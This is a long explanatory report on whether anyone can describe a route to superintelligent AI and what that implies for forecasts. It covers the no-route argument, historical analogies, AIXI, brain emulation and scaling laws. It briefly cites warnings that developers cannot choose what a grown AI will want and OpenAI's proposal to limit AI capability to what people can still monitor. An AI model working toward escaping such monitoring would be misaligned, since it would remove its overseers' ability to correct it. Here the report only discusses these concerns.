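# Whether anyone can say how to build superintelligent AI, and what that shows about when it will arrive

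## The claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Nobody has built it, and people who study the question disagree about whether it will arrive in two years, in fifty, or never. Part of the disagreement comes from a claim, often made by critics of the AI industry, that nobody can write down the steps from present AI to superintelligence. Some people infer that superintelligence must be far away. Others reply that experts could not write down the steps to powered flight or nuclear energy either, shortly before each arrived.

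### Superintelligence, AGI and timelines

The definition above follows common usage. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes systems that far outperform the most capable people at almost every mental task, a prospect that many people in AI take seriously. A more demanding definition compares the system with large organisations instead of individuals, so it would have to outdo a whole pharmaceutical company and not only its best chemist. Superintelligence could also consist of many programs. At a public discussion at Georgetown University in November 2026, Helen Toner, who directs the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that large numbers of AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) might together amount to a form of it. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported the exchange in *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究*.

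Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this as one of several definitions that suit whoever is doing the defining. David Krueger, who heads the organisation Evitable, told Scienceline (2026) that AGI means an AI "able to do anything a human can". A system could meet the first description and fail the second, for instance by doing most paid work well but failing at an unpaid task that any ten-year-old can do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the concept altogether, arguing that different problems call for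 different abilities, some of which conflict, and that no general intelligence exists, artificial or natural.

Much of the debate below is about AGI, and some of it is about superintelligence. An argument that AGI is far off also applies to superintelligence, since a system that beats the best humans at nearly everything also matches ordinary ones. But superintelligence could be distant even if AGI were close.

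An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. The most useful timelines give probabilities by year (a hypothetical example is 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2040), because a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. Many published timelines are less precise. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) declined to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said it would be moderately surprised if this took two decades. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

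### How developers make current models

The dispute centres on large language models, or LLMs, which developers train without writing the rules by which the finished model works. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, and runs it over an enormous body of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts the values slightly so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text, and it has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning because these help with prediction. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which involves setting the model tasks, such as writing programs or solving problems, and collecting many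 attempts at each. Software scores the attempts by running the program, checking the answer or applying a second model trained on human judgements. The procedure then adjusts the values again to make whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely.

The results by December 2026 are strong but uneven. Three years after OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school maths, the company's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda, a sceptic, recounts this in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic write code and run experiments, while staff still set the direction and judge which results matter, according to 林. 林 also describes an October 2026 test in which the evaluation project CRUX gave two leading models the research questions behind two unpublished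 papers. Each agent had seven days and $10,000 of model use, with further resources for experiments. The agents designed better experiments than their predecessors had in an earlier round, but the researchers who had posed the questions would still have rejected both resulting papers. CRUX noted that the agents had trouble dropping unproductive directions and responding to criticism. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

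### The no-route argument

A route here means a description of steps that would lead from present technology to a stated capability. The no-route argument is that since nobody can describe how to build superintelligence, it is not close. Its proponents argue for it in different ways.

Oscar Davies, a critic of AI forecasts, made this complaint after a long interview with Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, who expects superhuman AI within five to twenty years. Davies says guests in such interviews usually spend little time on how anyone will build AGI and a great deal on what the world will look like afterwards. When the interviewer pressed Sutskever on how engineers could get a machine to learn as people do, he eventually declined to share his ideas. Davies accepts that Sutskever may have had good reasons, but objects that the public still gets a date without a theory, engineering principles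 or an account of what learning or thinking is. His main objection is that forecasters who cannot say how superhuman AI will come about have given nobody a reason to believe their forecasts.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, criticizes an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Newport complains that Yudkowsky explained why such machines would be deadly but not how anyone would build them. He compares this to an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on the best fences for containing a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker thinks anyone is about to bring back dinosaurs, and would laugh if the speaker could offer only a feeling that genetics is moving fast. Newport anticipates the usual answer, which is that an AI slightly smarter than people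 will build a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a sleight of hand because it excuses the speaker from explaining how to build the first AI capable of such work.

That essay dates from November 2025, and Newport has held to the claim since. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He argues that enlarging LLMs will not be nearly enough and that many key innovations are still needed. According to 林's summary of a further essay, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in November 2026, Newport lists training data, scientific breakthroughs and computing power as possible limits on AI that improves itself. He also asks people who discuss future AI to say whether the problems they have in mind are computable at all, and how much time and resources solving them would take.

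Researchers inside the industry have made a similar case. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that many scientists thought AGI would require a new idea beyond neural networks that find patterns in data (quoted at length in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*). Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere and a former Google researcher, told the newspaper, "The technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there." Frosst said that current systems predict the next word or pixel, and that people do something very different. The newspaper also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (wording from Fortune, 2025). The survey question covered only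 current approaches, not when AGI might arrive by another method.

A technology analyst argues in a column carried by Today in the Markets that people had a theory of fission before nuclear weapons, and theories of gravity and rocket engineering before the Moon landings, but have no such theory for AGI. Nobody fully knows why LLMs work as well as they do or how much further they can improve, the analyst writes, so nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and read off the year the lines cross.

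With the rhetoric removed, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can now describe a method for building superintelligence.
2. A capability for which nobody can describe a method is unlikely to arrive soon.
3. So superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon.

Critics spend most of their effort on the first premise, but they mean different things by it. Davies and the analyst want a theory of what intelligence is and why a given design would produce it. Newport wants a realistic and specific plan. Frosst and the scientists in the *Times* say that at least one idea is missing, which is compatible with having most of the rest. A reply that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others. Yudkowsky would not accept that builders need a theory of the finished machine. *In Defense of Superintelligence*, dotterrer's reply to Newport, cites Yudkowsky's remark that developers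 craft the technology for growing an AI, which then grows the AI.

Critics usually leave the second premise unstated, though some give reasons for it. If a technology depends on a missing idea, someone must first have the idea, and then it must be developed into something that works. The scientists in the *Times* report set no minimum on how long the idea will take. The newspaper wrote that it "could arrive tomorrow", but that the industry would then need years to develop it. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a much longer estimate for development, holding that every new technology takes decades of sustained effort to become practical. Steam engines were pumping water out of coal mines from 1712, but it took 57 years for the separate condenser to make them efficient enough for much else. On this reasoning, how far off superintelligence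 is depends heavily on how long development takes and whether it has already begun.

"Soon" is also vague. The heads of some AI companies say superintelligence will arrive within five years, and several prominent researchers who doubt that LLMs can lead to it still say it will arrive within twenty. Somebody who denies that it will arrive soon could be contradicting only the first group or both.

### The reply from history

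On the opposite argument, even if nobody can describe a method for building superintelligence, it could still be near, as earlier inventions were. Leading experts could not say how to build an airplane shortly before the Wright brothers flew, or how to release the energy of the atom shortly before physicists found a way. Some of them denied that it could be done, and Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the atom as a source of power. Experts therefore seem unable to describe a method both when an invention is near and when it is far away. If so, their inability to describe one for superintelligence is poor evidence about when it will arrive.

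This reply does not show that superintelligence is near. It removes a reason for thinking it distant and puts nothing in its place.

A reader called Steven, who works on the safety of superintelligence and doubts that LLMs lead to it, gives a fuller version in the comments under Newport's Tyrannosaurus essay. He argues that technologies that once looked like science fiction have often turned up, and that twenty years is long enough to invent and develop several new approaches to AI. He asks readers to think of everything that has happened in the field since 2005. He also amends the dinosaur comparison, saying that a talk about fences would be quite sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, nearly all of them thought it possible, and the optimists expected success in five years and the sceptics in fifteen. In his version, the audience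 judges by how many capable people are trying and what they expect, instead of asking for a plan as Newport's imaginary audience does.

Another commenter draws the opposite lesson from the record, noting that people expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by the 2020s and that fusion reactors are always said to be fifteen years away. The commenter also doubts that a working example in nature proves much. Brains are physical, so reading minds should be possible in principle, but nobody seems close to doing it.

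### Impossible, far off, undatable

The no-route argument can end in three different places, and its proponents often move between them without notice.

If superintelligence is impossible, the probability that it arrives is zero in every year. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no model or algorithm could have the complexity needed to come close to human linguistic and social skills, and that machines taking over the planet is therefore mathematically impossible. Whether this is true doesn't depend on whether anyone has proposed a method yet. Steven answers that human brains already do these things, using some algorithm that nobody has worked out, and that the same algorithm running on faster chips and at larger scale would be superintelligence.

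"Far off" is a fairly confident forecast that the probability of superintelligence is low for the coming years and rises later, if at all. Anyone who says superintelligence is almost certainly more than twenty years away is claiming to know something about the next twenty years. Steven thinks 95% confidence or more is far too high, and would accept anything between 20% and 80%.

"Undatable" means that nobody can tell when superintelligence will arrive. Brooks writes that current methods of machine learning may run out of steam, and that we do not know when it will happen. The *Times* report says that there is no way of knowing how long the missing idea will take. This ignorance alone does not support "far off", because an unknown date could be next year. Mosaic Ventures' *Ways to think about AGI* says that we also do not know what AGI would be like. It might be a hundred times more intelligent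 than a person, or faster but no cleverer, or about as clever as a dog.

Newport's statement of September 2026 makes all three claims: nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines, nobody knows whether they are possible, and, if they are possible, many key innovations are still needed. The third claim is in tension with the first, because judging how much is left to do requires some knowledge of how to do it. A defender could answer that people can see several things are missing without knowing how to supply any of them, much as a person can tell that a car has no engine without being able to build one.

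The next two sections test the first premise, that nobody can describe a method. They cover what a description would have to contain and how much of one the proposed routes supply. The section on leaving the method for AI to find covers whether people need to describe it at all, which bears on both premises. The three sections after that test the second premise, that capabilities without a describable method do not arrive soon, against the logic of predicting discoveries, the famous inventions and the wider record of technology forecasts. The last sections before the conclusion cover the step from the premises to a forecast, including how much the lack of a method should change the probabilities and what forecasters do when nobody has described one.

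## What it means to know how to build something

Whether anyone can describe a method for building superintelligence depends on how much the description has to include. A chemist who knows how to make aspirin can write instructions that a stranger could follow to make it. A horse breeder has a less exact method for producing faster horses, which is to mate the fast ones and repeat, and may not know what makes them fast.

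It helps to separate five degrees of specification. The scale is this report's own, and it runs from the least informative description to the most:

1. Known to be possible: there is good reason to think the thing can exist, usually because something like it already does.
2. Exactly defined goal: a definition settles, at least in principle, which systems would count.
3. Search procedure: someone can write down steps that generate candidates, score them and improve on the better ones.
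4. Engineering plan: someone can list the parts and operations, with quantities, and say which of them nobody has managed yet.
5. Tested recipe: someone has followed the steps and got the thing, and others can repeat it.

A project can reach one degree of knowing how to build something without having reached an earlier one. For example, AI developers have had a search procedure for years but haven't agreed on what would count as superintelligence.

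### Brains as proof of possibility

Human brains are physical objects, so a physical system can have human-level intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further, arguing that because evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, engineers can probably do the same before long.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom object that Earth may be a lucky case. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced it, anyone asking how hard it is to evolve would live on a planet where it had. So evolution's success on Earth may be only weak evidence about how difficult the task was.

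How much this weakens the argument depends on what people should infer from the fact that they exist, which philosophers haven't settled. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of some relevant kind. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence arose on its planet, whether that was easy or took great luck, so finding this is no evidence either way. Other philosophers add the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for theories that contain more observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more such observers, so the theory that it took great luck becomes very improbable. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biology.

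They therefore look for evidence that the selection effect does not bias. The effect guarantees that intelligence arose in the line leading to humans, but not that anything similar arose elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. This rules out several ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve. It leaves others open, because all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and no other living species has progressed from a crow's level of intelligence to a human's.

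This objection applies to the step from "evolution did it" to "engineers will do it before long". It doesn't cast doubt on whether intelligence can arise at all. Evolution's success shows that it can, however poor the odds were, just as a lottery win shows that tickets can win.

Superintelligence requires a further step, since no brain is superintelligent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, because software has advantages that grow with computing power. Its operators can speed it up, enlarge its working memory, and copy it along with everything it has learned. This is a good argument if software can reach the human level at all, which Landgrebe and Smith deny.

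### An exact definition that no computer can run

Genewein and colleagues propose a contest as a working definition of superintelligence. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The contest is easy to picture, but nobody could stage it, and people could disagree about which problems to set.

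Two of the report's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier produced something exact. Their measure of intelligence is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Hutter also defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes the action given by

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

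Here *k* is the present step and *m* is the last. At each step the agent performs an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number that measures how well it is doing. *U* is a general-purpose computer, and *q* is any program for it that could model the world, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards as output. *ℓ(q)* is the length of *q* in bits.

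The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program whose output matches what the agent has seen so far, together with one possible future. Each program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length, so a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one that also matches. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. For the remaining steps, the alternating sums and maxima average over what the agent might observe and select the best action. The "arg max" at the front selects the present action with the highest expected total reward.

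No computer can carry this out. To evaluate the last sum, it would have to find every program with the right output, and some programs run forever without producing any output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs do. A computer can get closer to the answer by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how far off it still is.

Hutter also devised a version that a computer could run, which considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. Each extra bit of allowed length roughly doubles the work for each decision. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ programs a second would need about 80,000 years to try each of them once for a single decision.

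Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern engine. They also list doubts about whether it defines the right thing. Most of the tasks in the average interest nobody, and AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts in, because its world contains only computable things and AIXI is not computable. Still, the goal now has at least one exact definition, so critics can no longer call it hopelessly vague, though the definition brings a builder hardly any closer to achieving it.

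### Search procedures and what comes out of them

Developers create language models through a search procedure. No engineer wrote a method for solving the Navier–Stokes problem into OpenAI's models. A developer can write down the network's design, the training text, the scoring rules and the rule for adjusting the model's values, and a rival with the same hardware could follow those instructions to get a similar model. But even with a printout of every value, nobody at either company could fully explain how the finished model works.

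Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), express this by saying that AI is grown, not crafted. They mean this mainly as a warning, since developers who cannot read a mind cannot choose what it will want. But it also bears on the no-route argument, because if developers grow models, they could grow a superintelligence without a theory of how one works, much as farmers improved their livestock for thousands of years before anybody had heard of genes. Sutskever's failure to give Davies an account of learning or thinking would then not show that Sutskever cannot build a machine that learns and thinks.

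Davies reasonably replies that breeding works for some goals and not for others. Breeders have produced faster horses by mating fast ones for generations, but none expects to reach 300 kilometres an hour that way. Someone with a theory of muscle and bone could explain why and say roughly where the improvement must stop, while someone who has only the procedure would have to keep breeding to find out. People may be able to build something without a theory of it, but such a theory could still be very useful for predicting whether and when their procedure will succeed.

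Search procedures are also easy to state. For example, one could look for superintelligence by writing out every possible program in order of length, running each for a year, and keeping the first that passes a test for superintelligence. If any program would pass, and the test is a good one, this search will eventually find it. A similar procedure would find the text of a cure for every cancer. Nobody would say that either procedure amounts to knowing how to build superintelligence or cure cancer, because the search would take longer than the stars will last. A search procedure is a route only if there is some reason to think it will reach the goal with the time and computing power that somebody could have.

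Evolution is a search procedure that is known to have succeeded once, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat it on a computer. They assumed 10²⁴ neurons for all the insects alive at any time and raised the total to 10²⁵ to include other animals. Simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and another century of hardware improvement at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as developing immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, so their estimate doesn't show whether this route is feasible.

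There are several reasons, some stronger than others, to expect more from training language models. One comes from AIXI, which consists of a predictor and a planner. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that the predictor could account for most of AIXI's ability. In their view, a huge network that learns to predict internet text is a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor and improves with scale, and developers could add planning to it. They conclude that present methods might reach superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Even complete arguments would not show how much computing power superintelligence would take. The known approximations of AIXI also improve with more computing power, but they remain impractical.

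The record of past training runs is better evidence, because it concerns budgets that developers have actually spent. As developers enlarged their networks, data and computing power, prediction error often fell along smooth curves that they could extrapolate to the next model. But the curves track error at predicting text, and it is much less clear which new abilities a given drop in error will bring. Computing power alone doesn't explain the gains either. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly everything beyond toy problems, including chess, even with more computing power. The breakthroughs came from directing the search better, for instance with programs that estimate how promising a position is without playing it out. Extrapolating the curves therefore also assumes that researchers will keep finding such improvements.

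A search also needs a score that still works at the level it is meant to reach. Software can check a formal proof that no human could have found, so mathematical work can be scored well beyond human ability. Choosing which research question to spend the next five years on is much harder to score. Agents in the CRUX test had trouble dropping unproductive directions, which fits this pattern, though two papers are weak evidence.

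In *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the field is largely "flying blind" and that nobody knows whether any serious obstacle remains. If one does, they expect researchers to overcome it, as happened with image recognition in 2012, the board game Go in 2016 and fluent text in 2020. They named long-term memory and consistent planning as weak points as of July 2025, when models were floundering in a Pokémon video game. The week-long projects that the CRUX agents ran in October 2026 provide some support for their expectation that researchers will overcome such obstacles.

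In this argument, a whole field of people does the searching, rather than a training run. They try things, notice what fails and alter the training. This makes the argument harder to refute but less informative about when superintelligent AI will arrive. All the examples are obstacles that were eventually overcome, and according to the page, machines had done poorly for decades at telling a picture of a cat from a picture of a car.

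### An engineering plan for copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building software that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as the original would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the classic plan, drawing on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in Oxford the year before. A laboratory would preserve the brain, slice it and image every slice. Software would trace each neuron and its connections through the images and estimate how strongly each connection acts. A computer would then run the model with a simulated body attached.

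The plan includes specific quantities. Workshop participants generally agreed that the scan must resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible emulations by how much detail they include, and most participants thought the level needed was one of three neighbouring levels.

| What the software tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year on $1 million of hardware |
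|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between neurons and when each neuron fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier year in each pair assumes that computing gets cheaper at the pace of supercomputers, and the later one at the pace of ordinary machines. A project with a billion dollars could subtract 11 years from the earlier year and 19 from the later one. On that basis Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle level of detail is enough.

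The builders of a brain emulation would need little understanding of how a brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is from knowing what the layout is and how the parts respond to signals, and an emulation needs mostly the latter. They admit some exceptions, since researchers must know enough to recognise which data matter. They also say emulation is infeasible unless there is a level below which the details stop mattering. The three candidate levels differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require, so even this unusually quantitative plan leaves the amount needed very uncertain.

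Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reassessed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and found the same gap. They call the question of which biological details an emulation needs central and unresolved. Other parts of the plan have held up well. They estimate that storing images of a whole human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), compared with about one in the 2008 estimate. The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from around $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on fish larvae. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, sees a path to a complete wiring map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate put human proofreading alone at $7 billion or more. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at this resolution is still about a cubic millimetre,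 or 0.00007% of the whole.

Recording what living neurons do is harder. No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the most anyone has recorded is roughly half. Without such recordings, modellers must guess. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of real speed. The team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

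A map of a brain's wiring leaves much about the brain undetermined, as recent work on fruit flies shows. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a map of every neuron, and within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined these demonstrations and found that the Beat Saber program had learned a single track, did not generalise to others and made little use of its visual input. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of those connections or the electrical properties of the cells.

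Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades. The emulation would match one person, so reaching superintelligence would take further steps, such as running it faster or running many copies together.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom recommended brain emulation as a well-defined goal, unlike AI, where nobody could clearly measure how far away success was. Although emulation had the better plan, researchers have still not faithfully emulated a worm, while AI researchers have built models that solve prize problems in mathematics. One comparison can't establish a rule, but it shows that the more fully described route need not be the shorter one.

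### Which kind of ignorance

Brain researchers also have a tested method for a more modest goal, mapping a nervous system. Laboratories have made about ten complete wiring maps of *C. elegans*, and another group with the right microscopes could make one too. So scientists know how to map a worm's nervous system but not how to emulate one, although the two projects share most of their equipment.

Nobody can have a tested recipe for superintelligence until somebody has built it. The same was true of every invention before it first worked, so a critic who demands a tested recipe is using a standard that can't distinguish inventions that are near from those that are distant. It is fairer to ask for an engineering plan, because full or partial plans sometimes exist before an invention works. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, for example, came decades before spaceflight.

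Newport's sentence "We have no idea how to create such machines" is true if it means that nobody has an engineering plan with quantities for a superintelligence, but false if it means that nobody can define the goal or name a procedure that searches for it. People disagree about whether such a procedure can reach superintelligence, and the answer may differ among the four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Much of the argument under Newport's essay comes from treating these separate questions as one. For example, Steven answered that brains already do what the critics call fanciful, which was an argument that it is possible rather than the plan Newport had asked for.

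## How fully the proposed routes are described

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, is the most detailed public account of how AI might get from the human level to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of many agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI (the subject of the next section). Genewein (2026) returned to these pathways in November in *What comes after AGI?* and wrote that several technological routes to superintelligence were taking shape.

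All four pathways begin at AGI, by which Genewein and colleagues mean a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built AGI, so a route from present technology must also explain how to get there from today's models. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods, which add fine-tuning, long reasoning and software tools to the basic training on text, are not enough. Researchers are still trying to identify what else to add.

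### Scaling

Developers scale a model by making it larger, training it on more data and giving it more computing power, both during training and when it works on a problem. Genewein and colleagues track this using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that needs half the operations for the same result doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would.

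They extrapolate three trends. For about six decades, a dollar has bought roughly 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, such as recognising images as well as the best program of 2012, by about a factor of 3 a year. Together these give

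$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

times more effective compute each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

The product depends heavily on each factor. One recent estimate puts the gain from algorithms at 6 instead of 3, which would double the product to 22.5. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a budget of $100 billion would exceed $150 trillion after eight years, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the yearly factor would be 4.5, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three. If progress in algorithms stopped too, the same increase would take seventeen years.

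The factor of 3 for algorithms is a forecast of discoveries that nobody can yet describe. If researchers could list the changes that will let next year's training use a third of the compute, they would already be making them. Forecasters expect these changes anyway because similar ones have kept arriving for over a decade, mostly as many small improvements and only occasionally as a breakthrough like the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. So people in the field already base forecasts on undescribed methods, with some success. This works best for improvements that come in large numbers, since their average is steadier than any one of them. It helps much less in predicting when a single large idea will arrive.

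#### What scaling laws predict

To turn effective compute into a forecast of abilities, someone has to know what the extra computing buys. Part of the answer comes from scaling laws, the smooth curves mentioned in the previous section, which give a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of data it has seen. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

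*L* is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word), *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is error that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training data grow. Other researchers later revised the constants, but the shape of the curve held up.

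Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion values on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of about 1.94. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about a hundred times the computing and lowers the error to 1.81. The difference is easier to picture as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the error. Chinchilla's perplexity is about 6.9, so its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The larger model's perplexity would be 6.1.

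That is a precise prediction, but no one can infer from it whether a model with a perplexity of 6.1 can run a company. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to guess or depend on grammar and common facts. The few that depend on completing a hard argument barely affect the average, so a model could gain or lack an important ability with almost no change in its score.

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A test that counts only finished tasks would show a leap. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that at least some of the jumps reported in language models come from this kind of scoring. But to forecast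 the leap, you would need to know how many steps the task has and how the error rate per step falls as perplexity falls, and nobody knows either for most of the work a superintelligence would have to do.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in a policy proposal on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want to measure progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". They tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say what perplexity score should mark it, and no formula converts perplexity into a measure of how well people can monitor models.

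A newer technique, benchmark stitching, bases forecasts on models' measured abilities. It puts many models and tests on one scale, so forecasters can extend the trend even after models have mastered the older tests. Genewein and colleagues think this allows sounder extrapolations, but they still conclude that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in the best models' abilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

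#### What could stop it

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text may run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and can get worse. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero avoided this problem by training on improved versions of its output. Its network suggested promising moves, a search further ahead found better ones, and the network learned to suggest those immediately. Similarly, a language model can use a lot of computation on a problem, and its developer can train the next model on the best answers. This works only if the developer has a reliable way to score the answers.

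The physical limits are more familiar. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a July summary of an interview with Altman, reports that he named transistors and electricity as the main physical bottlenecks and admitted that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing it would need. Adding chips also gives less than a proportional gain if they spend a growing share of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

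Genewein and colleagues suggest that once AGI exists, scaling it up might be enough to produce superintelligence, without any cleverer model. An operator could run millions or billions of copies, each working far faster than a person, and they find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence. Their definition of AGI requires only the ability of a median person, though, and a million people of median ability would not obviously outdo a field of specialists in particle physics, however fast they thought. The argument is more convincing if the first AGI is well above human level at many tasks, which Genewein and colleagues expect because current models already are.

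Scaling is a search procedure on the previous section's scale. It is unusually well documented, with measured rates for all its inputs, and it is the only one of the four pathways for which forecasters have past data to fit. It falls short of an engineering plan because nobody can say how much effective compute AGI needs, let alone superintelligence.

### New paradigms

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of present methods, which large research communities are already working on, from paradigm shifts, which would replace today's network designs or training procedures. They think some evolutions will be necessary even to reach AGI.

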